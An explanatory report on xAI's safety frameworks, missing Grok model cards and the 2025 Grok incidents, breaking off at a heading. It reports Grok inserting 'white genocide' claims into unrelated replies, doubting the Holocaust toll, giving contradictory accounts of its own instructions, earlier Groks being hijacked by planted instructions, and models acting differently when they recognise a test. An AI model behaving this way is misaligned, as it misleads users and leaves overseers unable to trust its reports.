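# xAI's safety documents and the Grok incidents, 2025 to 2026

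## xAI, Grok and the safety documents that AI companies publish

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks), and it owns X, the social network once known as Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The business has since traded as SpaceXAI and, from October 2026, as SpaceXSI.

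xAI's safety record became a matter of public dispute in 2025, when the company missed its own deadline for a safety policy, released a major model without a safety report, and blamed staff for unapproved changes to Grok's instructions. Grok also posted antisemitic material on X that year. To judge these events, readers need some knowledge of what AI companies have promised to publish and what outsiders can learn from it.

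### A late start and a fast build-up

Musk registered xAI on 9 March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had existed since 2015 and Anthropic since 2021. Eleven researchers joined him, with Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google DeepMind, as chief engineer. Musk also signed an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced language models. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he announced a company to build them four months later. He argued that a "politically correct" AI would be dangerous and misleading, and said that xAI's would seek the truth above all. The company began as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh some public good alongside profit, but it had dropped that status by May 2024.

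The first Grok appeared on 3 November 2023. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) called it "the best we could do with 2 months of training" and promised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. Grok-1, the underlying model, scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% and its newer GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so Grok-1 was slightly ahead of the older model and well behind the newer one. The announcement linked to a "model card" for Grok-1, which xAI described as a summary of technical details. xAI presented safeguards as future work, saying it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

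Grok-2 followed in August 2024 and Grok 3 in February 2025. Between the two, xAI built the computing power to catch up. In 2024 it converted the shell of an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. According to *Our gigafactory of compute*, a page on xAI's website, others had told the company to expect the first stage to take 24 months, but it took 122 days. xAI then doubled the site in another 92 days, reaching 200,000 specialised chips by February 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), xAI's researchers said at the launch, late on 17 February, that Grok 3 had used 10 to 15 times the computing power of Grok-2. Two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) said the model had used ten times the computing power of earlier state-of-the-art models.

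The strategy worked by one measure, GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked. SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, that Grok reached the frontier of scientific reasoning on this test within two years of Grok-1, sooner than any other leading developer has reported. The comparison favours a company that starts building frontier models after its rivals are established, because it can learn from what is already on the market. Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" developed Grok by distillation from OpenAI's models, which means training one model on another's outputs. Catching up was still expensive. SpaceX reports that its AI business, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment.

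X gave Grok data and an audience. From its first release, Grok could draw on X posts in real time, and only verified X users could get early access. xAI bought X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion (Fortune, 2026), and Musk said that the two companies' "futures are intertwined". Grok also has its own X account, which replies publicly when a user tags @grok. Everyone reading a thread can therefore see a faulty reply that another company's chatbot would show to one person in a private window.

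xAI presents this exposure as a safety measure. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of its safety policy dated 30 December 2025, the company writes that watching the public use Grok on X speeds up its discovery of risks. That may well be so, but the method finds a problem only once the public has met it. The documents that AI companies publish about safety are meant to deal with problems earlier.

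### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes how the developer trained the model, the safety tests it ran and their results, and the safeguards it added. No single standard sets the contents, but the promises that the White House collected from AI companies in 2023 and 2024 come close to a checklist. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), broke those promises into 30 yes-or-no items. Seven of them cover public reporting of the model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety evaluation results, risks to society, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave before the company decides whether to release it.

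Outsiders can use a model card to check whether the company tested its model for risks such as helping with biological weapons, and to compare the score with those of earlier models and competitors' models. If the test questions are public, other researchers can repeat the test. Readers still have to rely on the company to be honest about what it ran and what it left out.

Without a card, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem, and gave a company zero on any item for which they found no public evidence. They acknowledged that the company might have kept the promise without showing it. The 16 companies averaged 54%. xAI had not signed, so it was not among them.

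A safety framework is a standing policy that covers more than one model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these frameworks as policies on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI", and adds that legislation now draws on them. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and the first company adopted a framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that recur among them.

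The central element is a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before it posed a severe risk. Two further elements concern testing. The company should try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and it should say when and how often it tests. The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, from theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model without safeguards. It has to limit misuse by ordinary users as well. Two elements state when the company would halt a model's release and when it would halt further development. The last two cover who oversees the policy and how the company revises it.

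Companies use quite different kinds of thresholds. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which takes judgement to decide. METR notes that xAI's policy and that of a smaller company, Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. xAI calls this kind of limit a risk acceptance criterion. It measures whether the safeguards work, but not how much the model knows about the restricted subjects.

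The numerical limit in xAI's framework lets outsiders tell from a system card whether a model passed. A model that answered 3% of the restricted questions would pass, and one that answered 8% would fail. But outsiders have to take the reported score on trust, because xAI developed the questions with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as an internal test. If xAI doesn't publish a card, readers know what score the model needed but not what it got.

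### System prompts and training

Neither document fully determines how Grok will behave on a given day, because xAI can also steer it with a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every conversation to instruct the model. Users usually can't see it. The model processes the prompt and the user's message as one text and generates a reply that fits both. An operator might use the prompt to set a tone, rule out certain subjects or tell the model which sources to trust.

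Training adjusts a model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model. It takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the habits it instils remain until someone trains the model again. An engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the weights. The new wording applies from the next conversation, and restoring the old wording undoes the change. The same model can also run under different prompts in different products, so Grok can answer differently in an app than on X.

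The system prompt works only because the model has been trained to obey it. xAI writes that it trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions take priority over the user's when the two conflict. Its framework lists the system prompt as one of several safeguards. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and the system prompt adds what xAI calls "high-priority instructions" to the same effect, including one not to deceive the user. Separate programs called filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it and, on a narrow list of weapons topics, replace the answer with a short refusal.

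When a chatbot such as Grok produces something outrageous, the output alone rarely shows whether the cause was the model's training, its prompt or a missing filter. If the prompt was at fault, the main questions are who had permission to edit it and who checked the edit. A fault in training takes far longer to repair, and it raises questions about what the company rewarded and whether it tested the result. A system card describes the model as the company tested it, but an edit to the prompt a month later can change the model's behavior without anyone publishing a new card.

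### What xAI agreed to in Seoul

xAI has been under a promise to publish a safety framework since 21 May 2024. On that day, the first of the two-day AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the occasion, lists xAI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, among them Zhipu.ai of China. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, who said the commitments established that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards" and would help lay the ground for domestic regulation.

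The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It sets one deadline: each company was to show how it had met the commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024, but some press reports have confused the two summits and placed the Seoul summit in February 2025. The government updated its page that month to add new signatories.

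Eight numbered paragraphs set out what a company's approach must cover. The company must assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It must say how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company must also assign responsibility and resources for this work, be open about how it carries out its promises, and explain how outsiders help check them.

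Apart from the eight numbered paragraphs, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices. One is to report publicly on a model's capabilities, its limitations, and its suitable and unsuitable uses. System cards do much of this, so the commitments xAI signed concern system cards as well as safety frameworks. The reporting commitment was weaker than the one on frameworks, which set a deadline and required specific content. It set no date or format and did not expressly mention safety test results. A company that released a model with a blog post full of benchmark scores could argue that it had complied, but the argument would be weak because the numbered paragraphs require openness.

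The Seoul commitments also let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. The commitments carry no penalties. Wang and colleagues regard this as the general weakness of voluntary measures, because a company can sign, do part of what it promised or none of it, and still look responsible. Still, anyone can check a signatory's conduct against the fixed text and deadline. xAI had a draft framework by the Paris deadline, and METR (2025) still marked it as a draft in a list of twelve frameworks that March.

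### Three explanations of the record

At least three explanations, which can overlap, could account for what xAI did after that. The company may have skipped safety work to save time and catch up with its rivals. Its record may also reflect Musk's own tastes and his direct interventions in the product. Or xAI may have rejected its rivals' safety practices on principle.

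## February to May 2025: a draft safety framework and a missed deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, it published eight pages under the title *xAI Risk Management Framework (Draft)*. In the opening paragraph xAI called the text a "first draft iteration" and expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development". It also planned "to release an updated version of this policy within three months".

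### Catastrophes and safeguards

The draft covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI focused on events that would kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Grok would apply "heightened safeguards" if a user asked it to act as an agent of mass violence or to give step-by-step instructions for committing it. xAI made an exception for vetted users such as outside safety auditors, who need to see what a model can do without safeguards.

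The draft focuses on catastrophes, as was normal for a safety framework, so it barely applies to what Grok posts in public about politics or ethnic groups. Those posts caused much of xAI's trouble later that year. A short part on "operational and societal risks" covers transparency, information security and a possible ID system for AI agents on the internet.

xAI named three safeguards that it "may potentially utilize". It could train Grok to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, or use "circuit breakers", a technique that interrupts the internal patterns behind a hazardous answer while the model is producing it. Most of the draft has this tentative tone, with "intend", "may" and "could" in nearly every paragraph. The firmest language concerns emergencies. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it would notify the police immediately. It would cut off the accounts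 involved if someone was using its systems in the event, and shut a system down completely if leaving it on would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

### Limits left as "X%"

xAI proposed six tests to measure how much help Grok could give an attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions from dozens of expert virologists about practical laboratory work. Two other tests come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether the model can find or fix an error in a biological lab protocol. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

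In the column where the limits belonged, xAI put "X%" and an example.

| Test | Limit in the draft | Score xAI gave for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | X% (e.g. 15%) | 22.1% for expert virologists in their own fields; 35.4% for the best language model in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | X% (e.g. 65%) | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | X% (e.g. 50%) | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | X% (e.g. 20%) | 38.4% for the average expert |
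| Cybench | X% (e.g. 30%) | 35% for the leading model in 2024, with ten attempts at each challenge |
| WMDP-Cyber | X% (e.g. 50%) | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the limits in a future version. The draft therefore lacked the thresholds that xAI had promised in Seoul. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the draft as having "largely consisted of placeholders". That is fair to the tables, and a little hard on the text around them.

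The example limits were strict, each lower than the score beside it. GPT-4, then almost two years old, would have exceeded the WMDP-Bio example by 17 percentage points, and the best model of January 2025 scored more than twice the VCT example. A capable general model could stay under such limits only if its developer had removed the knowledge or trained it to withhold the answers. xAI did not specify whether testers should leave the safeguards on. It probably meant that they should, because it wrote that safeguards count as adequate only when Grok's scores are within the limits.

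On that reading, a model that refused most virology questions would pass. It would also annoy students and biologists who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons, so a company trying to win users had a motive not to make the draft's "e.g. 15%" a firm limit. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored far above the draft's example limits, with 87% on WMDP-Bio and 60% on the text questions of the VCT, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

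The table also has no row for chemistry, although xAI listed chemical weapons among the dangers and WMDP includes questions on them. The draft appears rushed, since it describes BioLP-bench as open-ended on one page and as multiple-choice in the table.

Even with a completed table, xAI could still have released a model that exceeded a limit if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Its example was a model with strong hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers. A model can have that effect, but xAI would have decided whether it did, and the draft contains no procedure for an outsider to check the decision.

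### Measuring what a model wants

Loss of control covers harm that a system might cause without any user intending it. xAI named four properties that could make Grok harder to control: deception, power-seeking, "fitness maximization" (a drive to spread systems like itself) and incorrigibility (resistance to correction). It admitted that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed".

In the draft, xAI chose MASK to measure deception. The test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The example limit was a dishonesty rate below 50%, and xAI kept this figure in its final framework.

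The proposals on utility functions were more unusual. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a system values it. Researchers can estimate one by offering a model many pairs of outcomes, recording which it picks, and fitting numbers so that the preferred outcomes tend to get higher values. If outcomes that would give the model more power get higher numbers, for example, the model appears to value power.

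xAI proposed to measure such patterns as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Its example for coercive power was a correlation below 0, meaning that Grok should on the whole prefer outcomes that give it less power to force others. For non-coercive power and for fitness the examples were below 0.5, which would tolerate a moderate preference. The last measure was a corrigibility score, with an example minimum of 0.2. Here the draft is muddled. It glosses corrigibility as a system's concern with protecting its values from change, which is the opposite of the usual meaning, yet the table treats a higher score as better.

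It is uncertain how well such numbers would predict behaviour, because a model may choose differently in a questionnaire than when it has real tools and a task to finish. xAI acknowledged in December 2025 that a system may act differently when it recognises a test. By then the company had dropped the utility measures from its framework. Still, they were an attempt to measure something more directly relevant to loss of control than what MASK measures.

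The draft is evidence against the view that xAI rejected its rivals' safety practices on principle. The company took its tests from the same research community as its rivals, and Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser at the time of the Seoul summit, co-wrote both the VCT and MASK. Publishing a document takes little effort, and xAI had a public pledge to honour, but the pledge didn't require it to propose limits on how much an AI should care about power.

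### Which models the draft covered

The restriction to "future models not currently in development" excluded Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for models already in training.

The draft may also have excluded Grok 4. California law requires AI developers to disclose facts about their training data, and xAI attached its disclosure to the December 2025 framework. According to the disclosure, Grok 3 and Grok 4 began training "on or about September 2024", five months before the draft. It gives the same month for two smaller related models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1. Read literally, the draft covered none of these four models. The first listed model to begin training after February 2025 was Grok 4.1, in about May, and xAI had replaced the draft before releasing that model.

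The shared start date may have an innocent explanation, because developers often build a new model by training an existing one further. If Grok 4 grew out of the same initial training as Grok 3, xAI's staff could honestly have regarded it as a future model in February. Most readers would have thought so too, since the draft gives "future versions of Grok" as its example of what it covers. But xAI never defined when development begins, so the wording supports either reading.

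Whether the draft applied to Grok 4 hardly matters for the limits, because there was no number for the model to exceed, but it matters more for testing. xAI said it intended to run its chosen benchmarks on covered models before public release. It stated more firmly that it "will" have internal teams and qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards. If the draft covered Grok 4, xAI had committed itself to that work. Otherwise, the company's first safety framework placed no obligations on any Grok model it released while the draft was in force.

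### Grok 3 arrives without a model card

Musk and his team unveiled Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February. He told viewers, "This is kind of a beta" (Axios, *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*, 2025), and advised anyone who wanted a more polished version to "perhaps wait a week". xAI had pulled a planned voice mode from the launch because, Musk said, it was "still a little patchy".

In its written announcement on 19 February, xAI reported that Grok 3's reasoning version had scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The questions had come out only a week before. xAI also gave results on science, coding, general knowledge, long documents, images and video, and compared the model with competitors from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The announcement included no results from the tests in the draft framework.

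The announcement mentions the framework once, near the end, where xAI says it released the framework "last week" and is "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight and adversarial robustness". Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check, and adversarial robustness means making a model harder to trick. The sentence describes research interests and gives no information about how Grok 3 behaved. xAI also wrote in the announcement that the models were "still in training and will evolve rapidly with your feedback", even as paying X users got access.

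No model card for Grok 3 seems to have followed. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, used evidence gathered on seven AI companies between late March and late June. It found no relevant model card for Grok 3, no reported tests for dangerous capabilities and no reported safety testing by outsiders before release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the card that xAI published in August 2025 its "first model card". That overlooks the one for Grok-1, but it indirectly supports the finding that Grok 3 had no safety report.

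xAI had tested the beta model's mathematical ability, and it could have run its safety tests on the same version and dated the results. Its best excuse for not publishing a model card is the beta label, because a developer that changes a model every few days can reasonably argue that a detailed report would soon be out of date. That excuse was weaker four months later, when xAI still had not published a card.

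Other evidence suggests that a card for Grok 3 would have reported poor safety results. The Future of Life Institute reproduced results from HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists attempts to extract harmful answers, with 1 as a perfect score. Grok 3 Beta scored 0.45, the lowest of six models, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.98. In August, xAI disclosed in its card for Grok 4 that "previous generations of Grok" had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and had been easy to hijack with instructions planted in the material they were processing. xAI didn't name Grok 3 or say when it discovered these faults, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before Grok 4. xAI therefore told the public about these faults six months after releasing Grok 3, when it could say that new safeguards had largely fixed them.

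### The deadline passes

xAI did revise the draft once, and quickly. A second version, with the date 20 February in its file name, has nearly the same text. It corrects a misnumbered heading and leaves the slip about BioLP-bench in place. The one change of substance is a new exception: xAI would let Grok answer otherwise restricted requests if they covered information "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

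There is a sensible argument for this exception, because refusing to repeat what is in any encyclopedia protects nobody. But a chatbot can collect scattered public facts and put them in order, and the result may be more useful to an attacker than any of its sources. xAI also warned in December 2025 that advanced models "could help automate knowledge compilation" for weapons development, but it kept the exception in the same document.

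The second version could not count as the promised update, because it still had "X%" in the tables and repeated the plan to publish an update within three months. Counting from the original draft, that period ended on 10 May, and xAI had not published an update by then.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, drew attention to the missed deadline. In a press release of 19 February, it had already named xAI as one of ten Seoul signatories, out of sixteen, that had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). News outlets covered the missed deadline within days. On 14 May, Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI had failed to publish a "finalized" framework by its "self-imposed" deadline, and credited The Midas Project with the finding.

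xAI had written only that it "planned" an "updated" version, which is less than promising a final one. But any update with numbers in the tables would have been enough, and the company already had a set of examples to start from. xAI had also agreed in Seoul to specify its thresholds by February, so the three months were in effect an extension it gave itself.

xAI does not appear to have explained the delay in public, either in May or when it finally published. On 17 July the Future of Life Institute was still advising the company to strengthen its "current draft safety framework". The final text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), carries the date 20 August. That was 102 days after 10 May, or 92 days late if the count starts from the second version of the draft. Model Republic measures from the Seoul deadline instead and makes it six months.

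xAI has not explained the delay, so the reason can only be inferred. Pressure to catch up is a plausible reason, but a shortage of time can't fully explain the delay, because filling in six percentages is not much work. The hard part was deciding on limits that the next Grok might fail. xAI put off that decision until after it had released Grok 4, in July, with no numerical limit in force.

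## February and May 2025: unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

While its draft framework was unfinished, xAI twice had to explain edits to Grok's system prompt that it said nobody had approved. The draft covered weapons and loss of control, which neither edit involved. Each edit changed a few lines of text, and people outside the company noticed the results first.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

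Within days of Grok 3's release, users who asked it who deserved the death penalty got replies naming Donald Trump and Musk. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI first added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and planned a permanent fix once its engineers had found the cause.

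By 23 February users had found another instruction, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They found it by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and getting it to display the text it was working from. The Decoder places the line among Grok's search instructions, so it was apparently meant to make the model disregard critical articles it found online.

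The instruction did not work very well. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok displayed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. The model had probably learned enough about Musk in training to answer without the missing sources.

Babuschkin confirmed the edit on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had made a change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the person had previously worked at OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, that "Elon was not involved at any point", and that the employee would keep the job. Jones checked the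 reversal by asking Grok again, and this time it named Musk.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because xAI had left its prompts open for users to inspect. He had a point, since users caught the edit less than a week after Grok 3 came out. But the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep it from appearing in ordinary replies. Relying on users to find bad edits also means that those edits have already reached them.

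VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" The answer is unclear. Babuschkin's posts suggest that the employee consulted nobody, whereas The Decoder reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. If the change did go through review, the new employee was not the only one at fault.

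### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

The second edit went live at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours, the Grok account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people asked. The phrase refers to the claim that white South African farmers are victims of a campaign of racial killing. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised any such killings.

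A baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers at length, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Another user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a reply that didn't mention baseball. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists similar replies to questions about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes the same behaviour in response to a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok would apologise and then immediately return to the subject of South Africa.

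The replies treated the claim as disputed. The one about the pitcher called it "highly debated" and cited reports of high murder rates on farms, then added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". One would expect this mixture if the new instruction and the model's training pushed it in opposite directions.

New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

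xAI issued its statement late on Thursday, 15 May, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the text. The central sentence is in the passive voice and does not identify who made the change: "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". xAI said that the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which it did not name, and had violated the company's "internal policies and core values". It also said that the change had bypassed its existing review process and that it had conducted "a thorough investigation".

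xAI did not publish the offending lines. The nearest thing to them comes from Grok itself. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes replies in which Grok described an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the behaviour neatly. But a language model asked to account for odd behaviour can also invent an instruction that fits, and both Platformer and the DeepLearning.AI item warn against trusting Grok on the point.

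### How one edit reaches every reply

The public copies of Grok's prompts that xAI keeps online are mostly templates, meaning text with gaps that software fills in for each request. In outline, a reply on X comes about like this:

1. A user tags @grok in a post.
2. Software loads the current prompt and fills in the gaps.
3. It adds the user's question, along with context such as the surrounding thread and any search results.
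4. The model generates a reply from all of this, giving the operator's instructions priority over the user's.
5. The software publishes the reply under the user's post, normally without a person reading it first.

The next request goes through the same steps with the same prompt, whoever sends it. The model has no record of the previous wording, so it can't detect that its instructions have changed.

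The number of replies an edit spoils depends on its wording. The February line affected replies only when someone asked about misinformation, so most users would never have seen its effect. The May edit seems to have had no such condition, or else the model failed to apply it. A human assistant told to bear South Africa in mind would still leave it out of a conversation about baseball, but a model may not. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," the data-ethics lecturer Patrick Hall told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

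Editing a system prompt takes less work than other methods of steering a model. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the obvious place to go for someone who wanted a very quick change and didn't care what else it affected. Platformer contrasts the edit to Grok with a 2024 project in which Anthropic made a version of Claude focus obsessively on the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had to find the part of the network that represented the bridge and amplify it.

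### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

On Thursday, 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. There is ample primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records. Grok also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemned the genocide, but Czopek still classes the reply as Holocaust denialism.

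Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the explanation, which the Grok account posted in a reply on Friday. According to the reply, the change of 14 May had made Grok "question mainstream narratives", and the correction came on 15 May. Futurism (2025) collected other versions. One described the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical", and another gave the cause as both a "programming error" and a rogue employee. These are a chatbot's answers to questions about itself, and they contradict each other.

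xAI may never have given this explanation in its own name. According to the DeepLearning.AI item, the company attributed the reply to the unauthorised change, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. xAI's statement of 15 May supports The Decoder's account, since xAI mentioned a single political topic and did not mention the Holocaust.

A connection is plausible. If the May edit contained a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, as Grok's replies suggested, the model could have applied it to the Holocaust without anyone intending that. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because the South African replies had stopped within hours on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. Perhaps xAI removed the edit in stages. Otherwise the scepticism came from something xAI had approved, either in the standing prompt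 or in the model's training, and xAI could not blame a rogue edit for it. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing the edit and the times it was added and removed. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

### What ordinary change control would catch

Software companies routinely use change control, a set of methods for stopping one person's mistake from reaching every customer. These methods also apply to prompts, because editing a live product's prompt changes the product, just as new code does.

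| Control | How it works | The February edit | The May edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A second person approves the wording before it goes live | Easy to catch, because the line named Musk and Trump | Easy to catch, but someone got round the review |
| Access limits | Only a few people can change the live prompt | A new employee would probably have had to ask | Fewer people could have bypassed the review |
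| Logging | The system records who changed what, and when | Identifies the author afterwards | Identifies the account used, unless someone tampered with the log |
| Staged rollout | A small share of replies uses the new wording first, and staff watch for problems | Little help, because most replies looked normal | Likely to expose the fault before most users met it |

Testing would also have helped. Before an edit goes live, software can run a fixed set of everyday questions with the new instructions and compare the answers with the old ones. A few dozen questions about sport and television would very likely have exposed the May edit. Such a test takes minutes, so pressure to catch up with rivals is a poor excuse for skipping it.

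xAI did have a review process in May, and someone went around it. That means the process was at least partly a rule that people could choose to ignore, because a stricter system refuses any edit that lacks a second person's approval. There is a respectable reason to leave a way round. When a chatbot is telling people who deserves to die, engineers want to intervene at once, and they may not want to wait for a colleague to wake up. Other companies patch their prompts too: Platformer cites Drew Breunig, who found many such "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word prompt. The usual answer is to let an engineer make an emergency change but alert colleagues immediately, and to cancel the change automatically unless someone else approves it within a short time.

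Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer suing over his dismissal, alleges in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that he protested from December 2024 about the lack of resources and attention for AI safety. Kim has an interest in the case, and his allegation is about safety in general, not about who could edit a prompt. If it is true, though, weak controls over the prompt are less surprising.

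### The three remedies

xAI promised three things in its May statement:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty 24 hours a day, to respond to faulty answers that automated systems had missed.

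Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub invited the kind of outside scrutiny that had found the bad line in February. But the published text is a copy, and readers can't confirm that it matches the prompt in use. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged "xai"*, noted in July that xAI updated the copies by hand, and that they had never included a line the company's account blamed for that month's antisemitic posts.

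The other weakness is that xAI can steer Grok without changing the prompt. In April, The Decoder again asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 now both declined to name anyone, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment to the model's output. Changes in what Grok found online might also have contributed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other methods.

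Compulsory review was the most important of the three promises, because it could stop a bad edit before it reached users. It was also the vaguest, because xAI did not describe the new checks or say who would approve changes and whether the rule would also apply to executives.

The monitoring team could not prevent an incident, but it could shorten one. The May edit went live in the middle of the night in California, and a night shift with the power to restore the old prompt might have ended the incident in minutes. Platformer called the team "a rare Elon Musk investment in trust and safety", provided that xAI followed through. The company did not promise staged rollouts or testing before release, the two measures best suited to catching an edit that looks harmless but causes problems in use.

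### Who made the May change

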